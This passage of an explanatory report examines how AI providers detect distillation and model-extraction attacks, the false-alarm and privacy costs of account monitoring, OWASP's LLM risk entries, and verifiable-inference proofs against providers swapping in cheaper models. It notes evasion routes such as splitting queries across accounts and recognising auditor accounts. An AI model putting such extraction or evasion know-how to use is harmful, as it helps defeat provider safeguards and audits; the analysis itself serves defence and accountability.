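The coverage doesn't make clear whether the 0.1 per cent refers to requests, conversations or accounts. If it refers to requests, a customer who sent a million harmless ones could have up to 1,000 blocked. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so innocent customers may be charged for requests blocked by mistake. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic told customers it had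 turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

False-alarm rates measured in the laboratory can be lower than those in real use. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post by a company with an interest in identity checks, cites a traffic detector that had a 0.3 per cent false-alarm rate when its developers tested it. In Khilar's work on real conversations, thresholds chosen to give 1 per cent false alarms in early weeks gave 12 per cent in later weeks, because ordinary users' topics had changed.

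To find coordinated accounts, the provider has to compare customers, including those who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to trace the campaigns it reported in February. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* includes a reader's objection that the company can evidently identify its users easily. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. A mistaken identification could therefore affect a customer on other services too.

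Some customers require a provider to keep none of their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines a promise to keep no data with automated monitoring for misuse. A provider could check each request as it arrives and then delete it, but Khilar's pooled monitor needs several weeks of history. The provider could keep only numerical summaries of each account's questions, but these would still record roughly what each customer asks about. Khilar's timing method doesn't need the questions, but Chen found that even request logs without content can reveal sensitive topics.

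*FlowGuard* (2026) assesses each query on its content alone, so it doesn't need to track customers or their query history, and splitting queries across accounts doesn't affect it. But it protects intrusion detectors for energy systems, and a single query to a language model is much harder to assess, because someone trying to copy the model may send exactly the same coding request as an ordinary programmer.

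### Secrecy and the customer's right to check

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends restricting some of the fields that auditors want. Its 2025 list for language models includes "unbounded consumption", which covers both excessive bills and model extraction. Security Boulevard (2025) quotes or paraphrases the recommended measures as "apply user quotas and limits to restrict requests per user" and "Limit Exposure of Logits and Logprobs". According to SC Media, the entry also covers side-channel attacks on weights and architecture. These attacks exploit a model's input filters, not its timing or packet sizes.

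In the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti reports that the entry now focuses on requests that cost an attacker little and the victim a lot, especially with reasoning models. Spending limits address this risk. The new list also has "hidden context exposure" in eighth place, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the US agencies' advisory of 8 September the government's most detailed public account of the practice. The advisory recommends giving altered answers to suspected copiers, which creates a different problem for auditors. An auditor sends many similar test questions, the pattern Khilar's monitor flagged, and so might receive altered answers too. To the auditor, these would look as though the provider had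 substituted a worse model.

Providers have reasonable grounds to keep some things secret. Hidden reasoning is valuable to competitors, a system prompt may belong to a customer, and a shared cache can expose other people's text. Providers have less reason to hide a model's width or depth, because a rival would mainly learn about running costs, which matter most to the provider. But customers lose money when a seller substitutes a cheaper model or miscounts tokens.

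Reasoning tokens show how little customers can currently check. Customers pay for text they can't see and have to trust the provider's count. Panfilov and colleagues' attack happened to provide some outside evidence that the counts were right, but the attack no longer works, so customers can't repeat that check.

A provider could give full log probabilities to approved auditors only. But if it recognised an auditor's account, it could send that auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors would therefore need to run at least some tests from ordinary accounts, with the same fields as other customers. Song also sees problems with the other usual solutions: a signed receipt comes from the company the customer is checking, special hardware requires trust in the chip maker, and rerunning the calculation requires the secret weights.

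FlashProve-Next would instead have the provider prove that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is $(1-\sigma)^k$. With half the calculation wrong and 105 checks, that chance is $2^{-105}$. A provider that tried $2^{64}$ times to get a set of checks that missed the errors would have at most a $2^{-41}$ chance of succeeding. To catch a provider that got only a tenth of the calculation wrong as reliably, Song's method needs 691 checks instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much computing.

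At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the calculation every time and still pass. Song accepts this because the most likely form of cheating, sending the whole request to a smaller model, makes all the calculation wrong. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Even with fewer checks than the default, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Customers can verify such a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but the provider would need far more computing to prove every answer from a large commercial model.
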